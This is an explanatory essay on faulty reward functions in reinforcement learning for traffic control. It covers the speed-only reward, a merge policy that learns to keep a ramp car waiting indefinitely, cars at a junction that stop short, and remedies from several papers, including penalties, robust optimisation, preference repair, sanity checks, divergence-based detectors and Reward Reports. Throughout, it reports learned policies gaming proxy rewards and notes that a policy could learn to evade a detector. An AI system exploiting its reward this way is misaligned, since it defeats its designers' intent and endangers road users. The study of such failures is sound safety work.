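### Wrong weights, wrong concept, wrong scope

Pan and colleagues sort faulty proxies into three kinds. In a *misweighting*, the proxy includes everything the designers care about but weights it wrongly, for example by penalising hard acceleration too little. In an *ontological* error, the proxy uses the wrong concept, such as mean speed instead of commute time. In a *scope* error, the proxy measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a time. For example, if a city monitors speeds only on its highways, a policy can push congestion onto local streets.

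They tested four faulty rewards for traffic.

| Traffic proxy | Kind of error | Did the true reward fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Penalises acceleration too little | Weights | No |
| Penalises lane changes too little | Weights | Yes, abruptly |
| Uses mean speed instead of commute time | Concept | Yes, abruptly |
| Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes, abruptly |

They tried nine proxy rewards across their four environments, which also included a pandemic simulator, a simulator of diabetes treatment and an Atari game. Five led to policies with low true reward, and in four of those the drop was sudden. Nine hand-picked examples aren't enough to estimate how often faulty rewards lead to bad behaviour in general, but they show that it doesn't always happen.

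The main fault of the speed-only reward is that it measures only one car out of many. A second fault is that it rewards speed rather than travel time or safety. Hasan and colleagues corrected the first fault but not the second when they replaced one car's speed with the average speed of all 40.

Rewarding the speed of all vehicles doesn't deal with tailgating either. It gives the car a stronger incentive to remove traffic waves, which in practice requires a longer headway, but it doesn't penalize a short headway until that headway makes someone brake.

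### Stopping short of the junction

A similar failure occurred at a simulated crossroads of a major and a minor road. In *Automatic Intersection Management in Mixed Traffic Using Reinforcement Learning*, Klimke, Völz and Buchholz (2023) trained one central policy to control all the automated cars among human drivers. They wanted the policy to cooperate, for instance by slowing a car on the major road to let another in from the minor road, so the speed term in the reward counted human-driven and automated cars equally.

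Because the reward counted every vehicle's speed, the automated cars learned to stop far from the junction and let human drivers cross with no traffic in their way. But whenever a human driver appeared on the minor road, traffic on the major road was badly disrupted. Klimke and colleagues describe this behaviour as a local optimum, so the reward may have favoured a better policy that training failed to reach.

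They corrected it with a "reluctance" penalty:

penalty = 0.01 × distance to the stop point, in metres

The penalty applies to an automated car that has no vehicle ahead of it and is moving at less than 1 m/s. If several cars qualify, only the one farthest from the junction is penalised. The penalty is 0.6 points per step for a car stopped 60 m away and 0.05 for one stopped 5 m away, so a car can still give way but does better to stop near the junction. The rule has a gap, because a car creeping forward at 1.1 m/s from 60 m away would take 55 s to arrive and incur no penalty.

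With the penalty in place, throughput rose almost steadily as the share of automated cars increased, and delays fell nearly as much for human drivers as for automated cars. Traffic on the major road slowed slightly unless every car was automated. Klimke and colleagues set the penalty's weight to 0.01 based on what they observed in training. They used that weight throughout, so their results don't show how much of the improvement came from the penalty.

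### A correlation that breaks under training

Mean speed is a sensible measure in ordinary traffic, because when people drive faster they usually arrive sooner. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds its definition of reward hacking on this observation. The definition starts from a *base policy*, which represents ordinary behaviour. For traffic, the base policy is a network trained to imitate IDM drivers.

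The correlation *r* between the proxy and the true reward is calculated from many moments of driving under the base policy. For each moment, both rewards are expressed as the number of standard deviations above or below their own averages, and the two figures are multiplied. The average of these products is *r*. A reward is a reasonable proxy if *r* is above zero. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

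The invented example shows how the correlation between mean speed and short travel times can disappear. Suppose that in ordinary traffic all ten cars drive at the same speed, which is 15, 18, 20 or 25 m/s at different times. The correlation is then 0.99. Adding one case in which the ramp car waits an hour, with a mean speed of 22.5 m/s and a mean travel time of 400 s, changes it to −0.29. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so a designer who studied ordinary traffic would have no data on that case, but training a policy to raise mean speed would push it towards that case.

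Under the definition, a policy can be mediocre without counting as a hack. Based on the earlier rough estimate of unguided traffic on the 40-car ring, only the speed-only policy with 10-second holds would count as a hack.

Pan and colleagues had also found a negative correlation between the rewards for mean speed and commute time at the merge, but Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive one. The two results are compatible because Pan and colleagues compared whole runs by policies in training, while Laidlaw and colleagues compared single moments of human-like driving. The correlation depends on how the vehicles are driven, so a designer can't assume that it will hold when the policy changes. In most of Pan and colleagues' other tasks, the correlation stayed clearly positive even where reward hacking occurred, so a high correlation doesn't rule it out.

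### Penalising unfamiliar driving

If hacking takes a policy into situations that ordinary drivers rarely meet, a designer can penalise the policy for going there. Laidlaw and colleagues train it to maximise

average proxy reward − λ × √(χ²)

Chi-squared (χ²) measures how far the new policy's mix of situations and actions has moved from the base policy's. Each combination of situation and action has a ratio, which is its frequency under the new policy divided by its frequency under the base policy. χ² is the average of these ratios over the new policy's driving, minus 1.

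Because of the ratio, a policy is penalized more for spending time in situations that are rare in ordinary driving. If a policy spends half its time driving fast in free traffic, which makes up 30% of ordinary driving, √(χ²) is about 0.44. If it instead spends half its time blocking the ramp, which makes up 0.1% of ordinary driving, √(χ²) is about 15.8, or 36 times as large.

The theory also gives a value for the weight: λ = σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward in ordinary driving. If the correlation r is 0.9, λ is 0.44σ, and blocking the ramp would have to raise the average proxy reward by almost seven standard deviations to be worthwhile. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that a policy whose proxy gain exceeds the penalty calculated with this weight must also beat the base policy on the true reward. Their proof doesn't guarantee that training can find such a policy.

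In the merge environment the penalty worked well. These are medians of five training runs, and values closer to zero are better.

| Policy | True reward (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Imitation of IDM drivers (the base policy) | −2.28 |
| Trained on the proxy, no penalty | −57.38 |
| Trained on the proxy, penalty on unusual actions only | −1.29 |
| Trained on the proxy, penalty on unusual situations and actions | −1.15 |
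| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 |

With the penalty, the policy achieved 84% of the improvement over the base policy that came from training on the true reward, whereas without it the policy did 25 times worse than the base policy. A simpler penalty, which compares only the actions a policy takes in each situation, did nearly as well here but failed to improve on the base policy in the pandemic and diabetes simulators.

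The result depended on the weight, λ. At half the best value, the median was still good, but the spread between runs was so large that some must have failed badly. At a quarter of the best value, the median was −54. Laidlaw and colleagues picked the best weight by checking the true reward, which a designer who needs a proxy usually can't do.

IDM drivers on a crowded ring produce waves and rarely have 30 m of empty road in front of them. Penalising a policy for departing from their behaviour would therefore discourage the long headway that smooths traffic by absorbing waves, until the gain in proxy reward outweighed the penalty. If the reference drivers tailgate, the penalty also does nothing to stop the policy from tailgating.

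### Training against the worst plausible reward

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) extends the idea in the same merge environment. Its method, Max-Min, trains the policy to do as well as possible under the worst reward among all those with a given correlation with the proxy. A second version, Linear Max-Min, limits these rewards to weighted sums of features that a designer has listed, which excludes absurd rewards.

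Their description also shows that the proxy reward combines mean speed, acceleration and headway, with weights of 1, 1 and 0.1. The true reward replaces speed with commute time. So the ramp-blocking policy emerged even though the proxy reward had a headway term.

The next table compares their methods with Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty. Every policy was trained on the proxy alone. The true rewards are on a different scale from those in the previous table. In the last two columns, zero is the average for the reference policy, which imitates IDM drivers.

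| Policy | True reward | Worst weighted sum, with speed as a feature | Worst weighted sum, with commute time instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −1,004 | 0 | 0 |
| Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty | −666 | −0.69 | −0.83 |
| The same, with a better-trained detector | −799 | −0.44 | −0.45 |
| Max-Min | −750 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| Linear Max-Min | −675 | +0.20 | −0.12 |

The older penalty still gave the best true reward, by a small margin, but the new methods did better in the worst case. Linear Max-Min beat the reference policy in the worst case only when the list of features included speed, as it had in training. It lost this advantage when commute time replaced speed, so it protected against wrong weights but not against using the wrong feature.

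Liu and colleagues also report the weights in the worst sum for each policy, as a guide to where the reward is most open to abuse, and they single out headway. When speed is among the features, headway has the largest weight for three of the four trained policies. The exception is the policy trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty, for which the weight on speed is slightly higher, at 0.71 against 0.69. The large weights on headway mean that the policies would score badly if the designers turned out to care a lot about it, not that the policies tailgated.

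The "detector" in the table is a second network that estimates χ² by learning to distinguish the policy's driving from the reference policy's. Liu and colleagues found that it barely learned in the original code, where its error stayed near 1.4, the level expected from guessing. More training brought the error below 0.2, but the better detector led to a worse true reward. The theory may therefore explain less of the penalty's success at the merge than the earlier results suggested.

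Choosing *r* is still a problem for the new methods. Liu and colleagues chose 0.3 for traffic because it gave the best worst-case result, a criterion that at least doesn't require the true reward. With *r* at 0.1, Max-Min scored −1,428, worse than the reference policy, so a poor choice can bring back the failure the method was supposed to prevent.

### Repairing the reward with comparisons

A designer can also ask people which of two drives they prefer and use the answers to correct the reward. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) keep the original proxy reward and learn a correction to add to it. In each round, they train a policy on the current reward, pair its drives with those of a reference policy, collect preferences between them, and update the correction.

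The method assumes that the probability of preferring drive A to drive B depends on the difference between their total rewards:

probability of preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^(reward of B − reward of A))

Suppose the proxy gives 20 points to a drive in which the car merges and 22.5 to one in which it blocks the ramp. The formula predicts that only 8% of people would prefer the merge. If most people do prefer it, the correction has to change. Taking 5 points off the drive that blocks the ramp raises the prediction to 92%.

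Adding 5 points to the merge would fit the answers equally well. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues favour corrections that lower the rejected drive's score, because they assume that most faulty rewards overrate bad behaviour. They also keep the correction close to zero wherever the proxy already ranks a pair correctly. They relax both rules as training goes on, in case the assumption is wrong.

In traffic, the repaired reward produced policies that beat the reference policy. After two rounds it did about as well as a standard method that learns the whole reward from preferences, and it was more stable later. Traffic was the only one of the four environments where the repair method never gained a statistically significant lead over every alternative. The averages come from only three training runs. The repaired traffic reward held up when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained policies on it for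 longer, which is encouraging because longer training often exposes faults.

A program, not people, generated the preferences from the true reward, with some randomness, so they always reflected the cars on the ramp. A person watching a video of fast-moving highway traffic might not notice that one car had been standing on the ramp the whole time, so human judgments could leave out some vehicles, just as a formula can.

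### The case for a local reward

Each of these remedies needs a reference policy, an estimated correlation or preference data, none of which a speed-only reward requires. A reward that covers more vehicles also needs data on them, which on a real highway must come from cameras, communication between cars or a traffic service.

The shortage of speed data is less of a problem when a policy is trained in simulation, where every car's speed is available. The policy itself can run without that information, as Wu and colleagues' did. The shortage matters more if the policy keeps learning on the road, or if someone wants to check whether it is helping there.

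A local reward has an advantage in training because it responds clearly to what the car does. If one car out of 40 speeds up by 1 m/s, the average speed rises by 0.025 m/s. If the other 39 cars' speeds each vary independently by about 1 m/s, those variations alone change the average by about 0.16 m/s, six times as much. The learning algorithm therefore needs many more trials to detect the car's contribution to the average. The robustness of Poudel and colleagues' own-speed policy also gives local rewards some support, although that policy had a forecast of congestion as well.

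The local reward is therefore a sensible choice on a single-lane ring. On an open road, the Nashville team's reward for the controlled car and its 24 followers is a reasonable compromise, because it includes the people who benefit from smoothing without adding noise from the whole highway.

At a merge, it is not enough to reward either one car's speed or the average speed of all cars. Rewarding shorter travel times instead helps only if the average includes unfinished trips. In the ten-car example, a ramp car that never merges never completes its trip, so the mean over completed trips would fall from 50 s to 40 s and the blocked ramp would look like an improvement. A penalty on the longest wait would account for the blocked car, but it could encourage a car to force its way into traffic with too little headway, so the designer would still need a separate limit on how closely the car may follow.

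## How can a faulty traffic reward be found before the car is on the road?

A designer can find many faults in a reward before training by writing down a few drives whose ranking people would agree on, calculating the total reward for each, and checking whether the totals match that ranking. Other faults appear only after a policy has been trained, and the designer has to look for them in simulation, using measures that the reward leaves out.

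### Eight checks on a formula

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, drew up eight sanity checks for rewards. They applied them to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten in depth, mostly by writing to the papers' authors.

| Check | What to look for | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reward shaping | Points for behaviour that usually helps, such as keeping to the middle of the lane, instead of for results | 13 of 19 papers, and arguably 2 more |
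| 2. Order of preference | Two drives that people would rank one way and the reward the other | 7 of 9 rewards score a crash above staying parked |
| 3. Risk tolerance | A reward that favours driving at a crash risk people wouldn't accept | All 9 |
| 4. Loopholes | Bad behaviour in trained policies that the reward encourages | One mild case |
| 5. Missing attributes | Results that people care about and the reward omits | No count |
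| 6. Redundant attributes | Two terms that measure the same result | No count |
| 7. Trial and error | Adjusting the reward until the policy behaves well | All 8 papers whose authors described their process |
| 8. Incomplete description | No statement of the full reward, discount factor, time step or conditions that end an episode | 9 of 10 papers |

Failing any of checks 1 to 4 means that the reward has a problem, while failing any of the others is only a warning.

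Knox and colleagues classify a reward for keeping farther from other cars as reward shaping, so a penalty for small headways would fail the first check even though it discourages tailgating. They advise designers to define shaping terms separately from the true objective and to report both totals. That seems a sensible compromise for traffic, because collisions in simulation understate the danger of a short headway.

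The Nashville team went through five versions of its reward, which looks like trial and error. The objection to trial and error is that the final reward may work only with the learning algorithm and training time used to tune it. Knox and colleagues make an exception for changes made because a policy's behaviour showed the designer that the reward measured the wrong thing. The Nashville team's change from one car's fuel use to that of 25 cars is arguably a change of this kind.

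The 2024 paper by Hasan and colleagues would also fail the eighth check, because it leaves out the collision rule and how discounting applies.

### Crashing, parking and arriving

For the third check, Knox and colleagues compare a car that stays parked with one that sets out and either arrives or crashes halfway. If *p* is the probability of arriving, driving and parking score the same when

reward for parking = p × reward for arriving + (1 − p) × reward for crashing

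In a worked example, parking scores −5, arriving 10 and crashing −10. The equation gives a break-even chance of arriving of p = 0.25, so driving scores better than parking as long as the risk of a crash is below 75%. For a 1 km trip, that limit is equivalent to one collision every 0.83 km.

Seven of the nine rewards have no such limit, because a crash halfway scores more than parking. A car would earn more by setting out even if it were certain to crash. The other two rewards do have limits:

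| Reward | Parking | Arriving | Crashing | Crash risk at which driving and parking score the same | Distance per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing an intersection | −1 | 0.8 | −10.1 | 16.5% | 0.11 km |
| Driving through a crowd | −120 | −31 | −2,342 | 3.8% | 1.02 km |

(For the second reward, the paper's printed crash score of −515.71 omits the part of the penalty that depends on speed, but its final result includes that part.) Even this reward, the strictest of the nine, favours driving with 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre as the team's rough estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17.

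One of the rewards that failed was a speed-only reward from a racing game. It gave 0 points for parking, 532,980 for crashing halfway and 1,065,960 for finishing. Knox and colleagues point out that a racing game doesn't have to meet the safety standards of real roads, but the speed-only reward on the 40-car ring also scores a crash above staying parked. If traffic with waves averages 7 m/s, a full 300-second episode earns 21,000 points, a crash halfway earns 10,500, and staying parked earns nothing.

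A large enough collision penalty would fix this. The car earns ten points per metre, so a limit of one collision per 2,000 km, roughly the collision rate of drunk teenage drivers, needs a penalty of 20 million points. With a penalty that large, a policy that still drives badly may learn not to move at all. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a smaller penalty and raising it as the policy improves. They also propose measuring every term in money, which would give designers a basis for choosing the weights. For example, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020.

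Parking isn't a realistic alternative on a single-lane ring, where it would stop everyone. But the same equation works for other choices, such as whether to tailgate. Suppose a car can follow safely at 11 m and earn 21,000 points, or close up to 3 m and earn 80 more, with some risk of a crash halfway:

21,000 = p × 21,080 + (1 − p) × 10,500

This gives p = 0.992. Closing the gap to the car ahead therefore earns more on average as long as it raises the chance of a crash by less than 0.76 percentage points per episode. At that limit, the car would crash about every 280 km, seven times as often as the drunk teenage drivers.

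### Three drives on the 40-car ring

The second check compares whole drives. Suppose traffic averages 7 m/s with waves and 9 m/s without them, and each drive lasts 300 s. A tailgating car closes the gap to the car ahead from 11 m to 3 m in the first 4 s and stays there. A smoothing car drops back 20 m in the first 20 s, and the whole ring speeds up to 9 m/s after a minute. A crawling car drives at a steady 4 m/s with about 200 m of empty road ahead and the other cars queueing behind it.

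Most people would put smoothing first, and would prefer ordinary following at 11 m to either tailgating or crawling. They might disagree about which of those two is worse, so the test ignores that pair. The speed-only reward gives these totals:

| Drive | Ring, no discounting | Ring, 0.99 per step | Open single-lane road, no discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | 25,600 | 614 | 20,800 |
| Ordinary following | 21,000 | 700 | 21,000 |
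| Tailgating | 21,080 | 766 | 21,080 |
| Crawling | 12,000 | 400 | 12,000 |

Without discounting, the only error on the ring is that tailgating scores 80 points more than ordinary following. Knox and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison for finding loopholes. They suggest scoring a drive that contains the bad behaviour, then scoring the same drive changed only as much as needed to remove it.

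In the other two columns, tailgating scores highest and smoothing scores less than ordinary following. All three columns use the same formula, so a designer can't judge it without knowing the road and the discount factor. Knox and colleagues leave discounting out of their calculations because they treat it as an aid to learning, not as part of the task, but anyone predicting what a policy will learn has to include it.

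A crash after 10 s is also worth adding to the list, because some reward functions, including the 2024 one from Hasan and colleagues, can give an early crash a higher score than continuing to drive.

This test takes an afternoon and needs no simulator, but it finds only failures that somebody has thought of. Few designers would have thought to include a car that waits on a ramp forever.

### Ranking hundreds of drives

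*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) summarizes this comparison with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which is the share of pairs of drives that the reward ranks as people do, minus the share it ranks the other way. A score of 1 means full agreement, and −1 means the order is reversed. When the three drives compared are smoothing, ordinary following and tailgating, the speed-only reward scores 0.33 on the ring without discounting and −1 in the other two cases. Every pair counts equally, so ranking a pair wrongly by 80 points lowers the coefficient as much as ranking it wrongly by thousands.

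The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient needs people's preferences but no formula for the true objective. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) studies whether the coefficient can guide people who write rewards by hand, and adapts it to train reward models directly on human preferences.

Designers can now ask a language model to write the reward. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) tested this on a simulated Flow highway. They gave Gemini 3 a description of the objective, then compared how its reward ranked 500 drives with the correct ranking. The table shows the coefficients, averaged over three runs.

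| Description given to the model | Objective: mean speed | Objective: mean speed and safe distances |
|---|---|---|
| What a careful person might write | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| Highly detailed, based on the actual formula | 1.00 | 0.17 |

A coefficient of 0.27 means the reward ranked about 64% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The more detailed description didn't help. The team's own method, in which the language model judges pairs of imagined drives and a program fits a reward to its answers, did no better at including safe distances. It scored about 0.20 with the more detailed description and close to zero with the less detailed one.

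A reward that balances speed against headway therefore seems much harder to specify than one for speed alone, although this is one simulated highway and the team didn't train policies on the rewards. A high coefficient also shows only that a reward matches the stated objective, even if that objective is flawed. Mean speed had the perfect score, but it was also the objective that led larger networks to block the ramp. The 500 drives came from policies trained on the correct reward, so they may include few of the strange drives that a faulty reward would produce.

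### Measures to keep out of the reward

After training a policy, the designer needs to evaluate it with measures that were not used in training. Training improves the policy's score on whatever the reward includes, so a good score there is weak evidence that traffic has improved. Five other measures would expose most of the faults in traffic rewards.

| Measure | Fault it exposes | What it can miss |
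|---|---|---|
| Lowest time headway | Tailgating, even at a steady speed | How long the car stayed that close |
| Lowest time to collision | Approaching too fast, or surging and braking | Tailgating at the leader's speed |
| Average speed of the cars behind | A gain for the controlled car that delays others | Cars held up elsewhere, such as on a ramp |
| Throughput | Crawling, or leaving very long gaps | Tailgating, or one blocked car on a busy road |
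| Longest delay of any one car | A car that never merges | Small delays spread over many cars |

The drives on the ring show that one measure isn't enough. Ordinary following and tailgating both give a throughput of 1,575 cars an hour, but tailgating reduces the time headway from 1.6 s to 0.4 s. Crawling gives a very long time headway but cuts throughput to 900 cars an hour. The controlled car's average speed, which makes up most of the congestion factor, differs by only 0.4% between ordinary following and tailgating.

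In their traffic example, Gilbert and colleagues use measures outside the reward, including throughput, the number of vehicles per metre, and the longest time any vehicle spends in the area. An unusually long time would reveal a car stuck on a ramp. They also record the length of each simulated run, which is shorter when cars collide.

### Comparing a policy with a trusted one

These measures work only if someone chooses the right ones. Pan and colleagues tried a more general approach, looking for policies that behave differently from a trusted one. People have checked the trusted policy and found it acceptable, though it may not be the best available.

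Their detectors run the unknown policy in simulation. Every ten steps, they compare how likely each policy is to choose each action in that situation. They measure the difference with either the Jensen–Shannon divergence or the Hellinger distance, both of which are zero when the probabilities match and grow as they move apart. The unknown policy's score is either the average or the range of these differences over the run.

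One of the researchers used each policy's true reward to label it acceptable or problematic, and the team left out unclear cases. The table shows how often a detector gives a problematic policy a higher score than an acceptable one, which random guessing would do 50% of the time.

| Traffic task | Policies (problematic) | Average Jensen–Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
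| Merge, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, speed measured only nearby | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, mean speed replaces commute time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |

None of the detectors is reliable on all four tasks. The two that use averages do little better than guessing when the reward uses mean speed instead of commute time, which is the error that led to the blocked ramp.

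The samples are also very small. The first task has three acceptable policies, so a change in the score of one could move the result by up to 33 percentage points. Pan and colleagues report F-1 scores, which account for both false alarms and missed cases. All three detectors score 0.824 on the first task, but so would a detector that flagged all ten policies. On the task with the blocked ramp, the range detector scores 0.842, while flagging every policy would score 0.47.

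A larger problem is that unusual driving isn't always bad, since a car needs an unusually long headway to absorb a traffic wave. The detectors are therefore better for choosing policies for a person to examine than for rejecting policies automatically. Pan and colleagues also acknowledge that if a detector is added to the training objective, the policy may learn to evade it.

### A record of the reward and its failures

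Some harms begin only when other drivers respond to the system, so no test in simulation will find them all. Gilbert and colleagues propose Reward Reports, which are meant to stay in use after deployment. Each report covers what the system optimises and why, who it affects, how its designers tested it, and its known failures. It also lists the measures kept outside the reward, the events that should prompt a review, and every later change. In *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) argue that outside bodies should use such reports to oversee learning systems in safety-critical areas.

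In the hypothetical traffic example, California's transport department, Caltrans, uses a Flow policy to guide automated cars near an exit from the CA-24 freeway. The reward is based on traffic speed and the controlled cars' headways. The system starts in January 2021, but by February it is performing worse than it did in simulation. Engineers trace the problem to the simulated road, which was too short for realistic traffic to develop. They lengthen it from 500 m to 800 m and retrain the policy.

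In April, officials notice that the system slows diesel vehicles near the exit. They start tracking these vehicles separately but leave the policy alone, because there have been no extra accidents or complaints from drivers. In May, they find that far fewer diesel vehicles are using the exit. In June, residents of nearby Emeryville complain that the vehicles are now driving through their streets, bringing a lot more noise and slightly more air pollution. The cities call an emergency meeting and set up a task force.

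No term in the reward measured noise, pollution or traffic on those streets, and the simulation didn't include them. Fewer diesel vehicles at the exit could have looked like a success, since the report treats lower congestion there as an improvement.

The story is invented, so it doesn't show that Reward Reports work, but it suggests a weakness in how the officials used theirs. They had the relevant figures by May but acted only after residents complained. The report calls for a review after any "significant" shift in the outside measures, but leaves the agencies to decide later what counts as significant. If they had agreed in January on how large a fall in any type of traffic would trigger a review, the May figures could have prompted one a month earlier.
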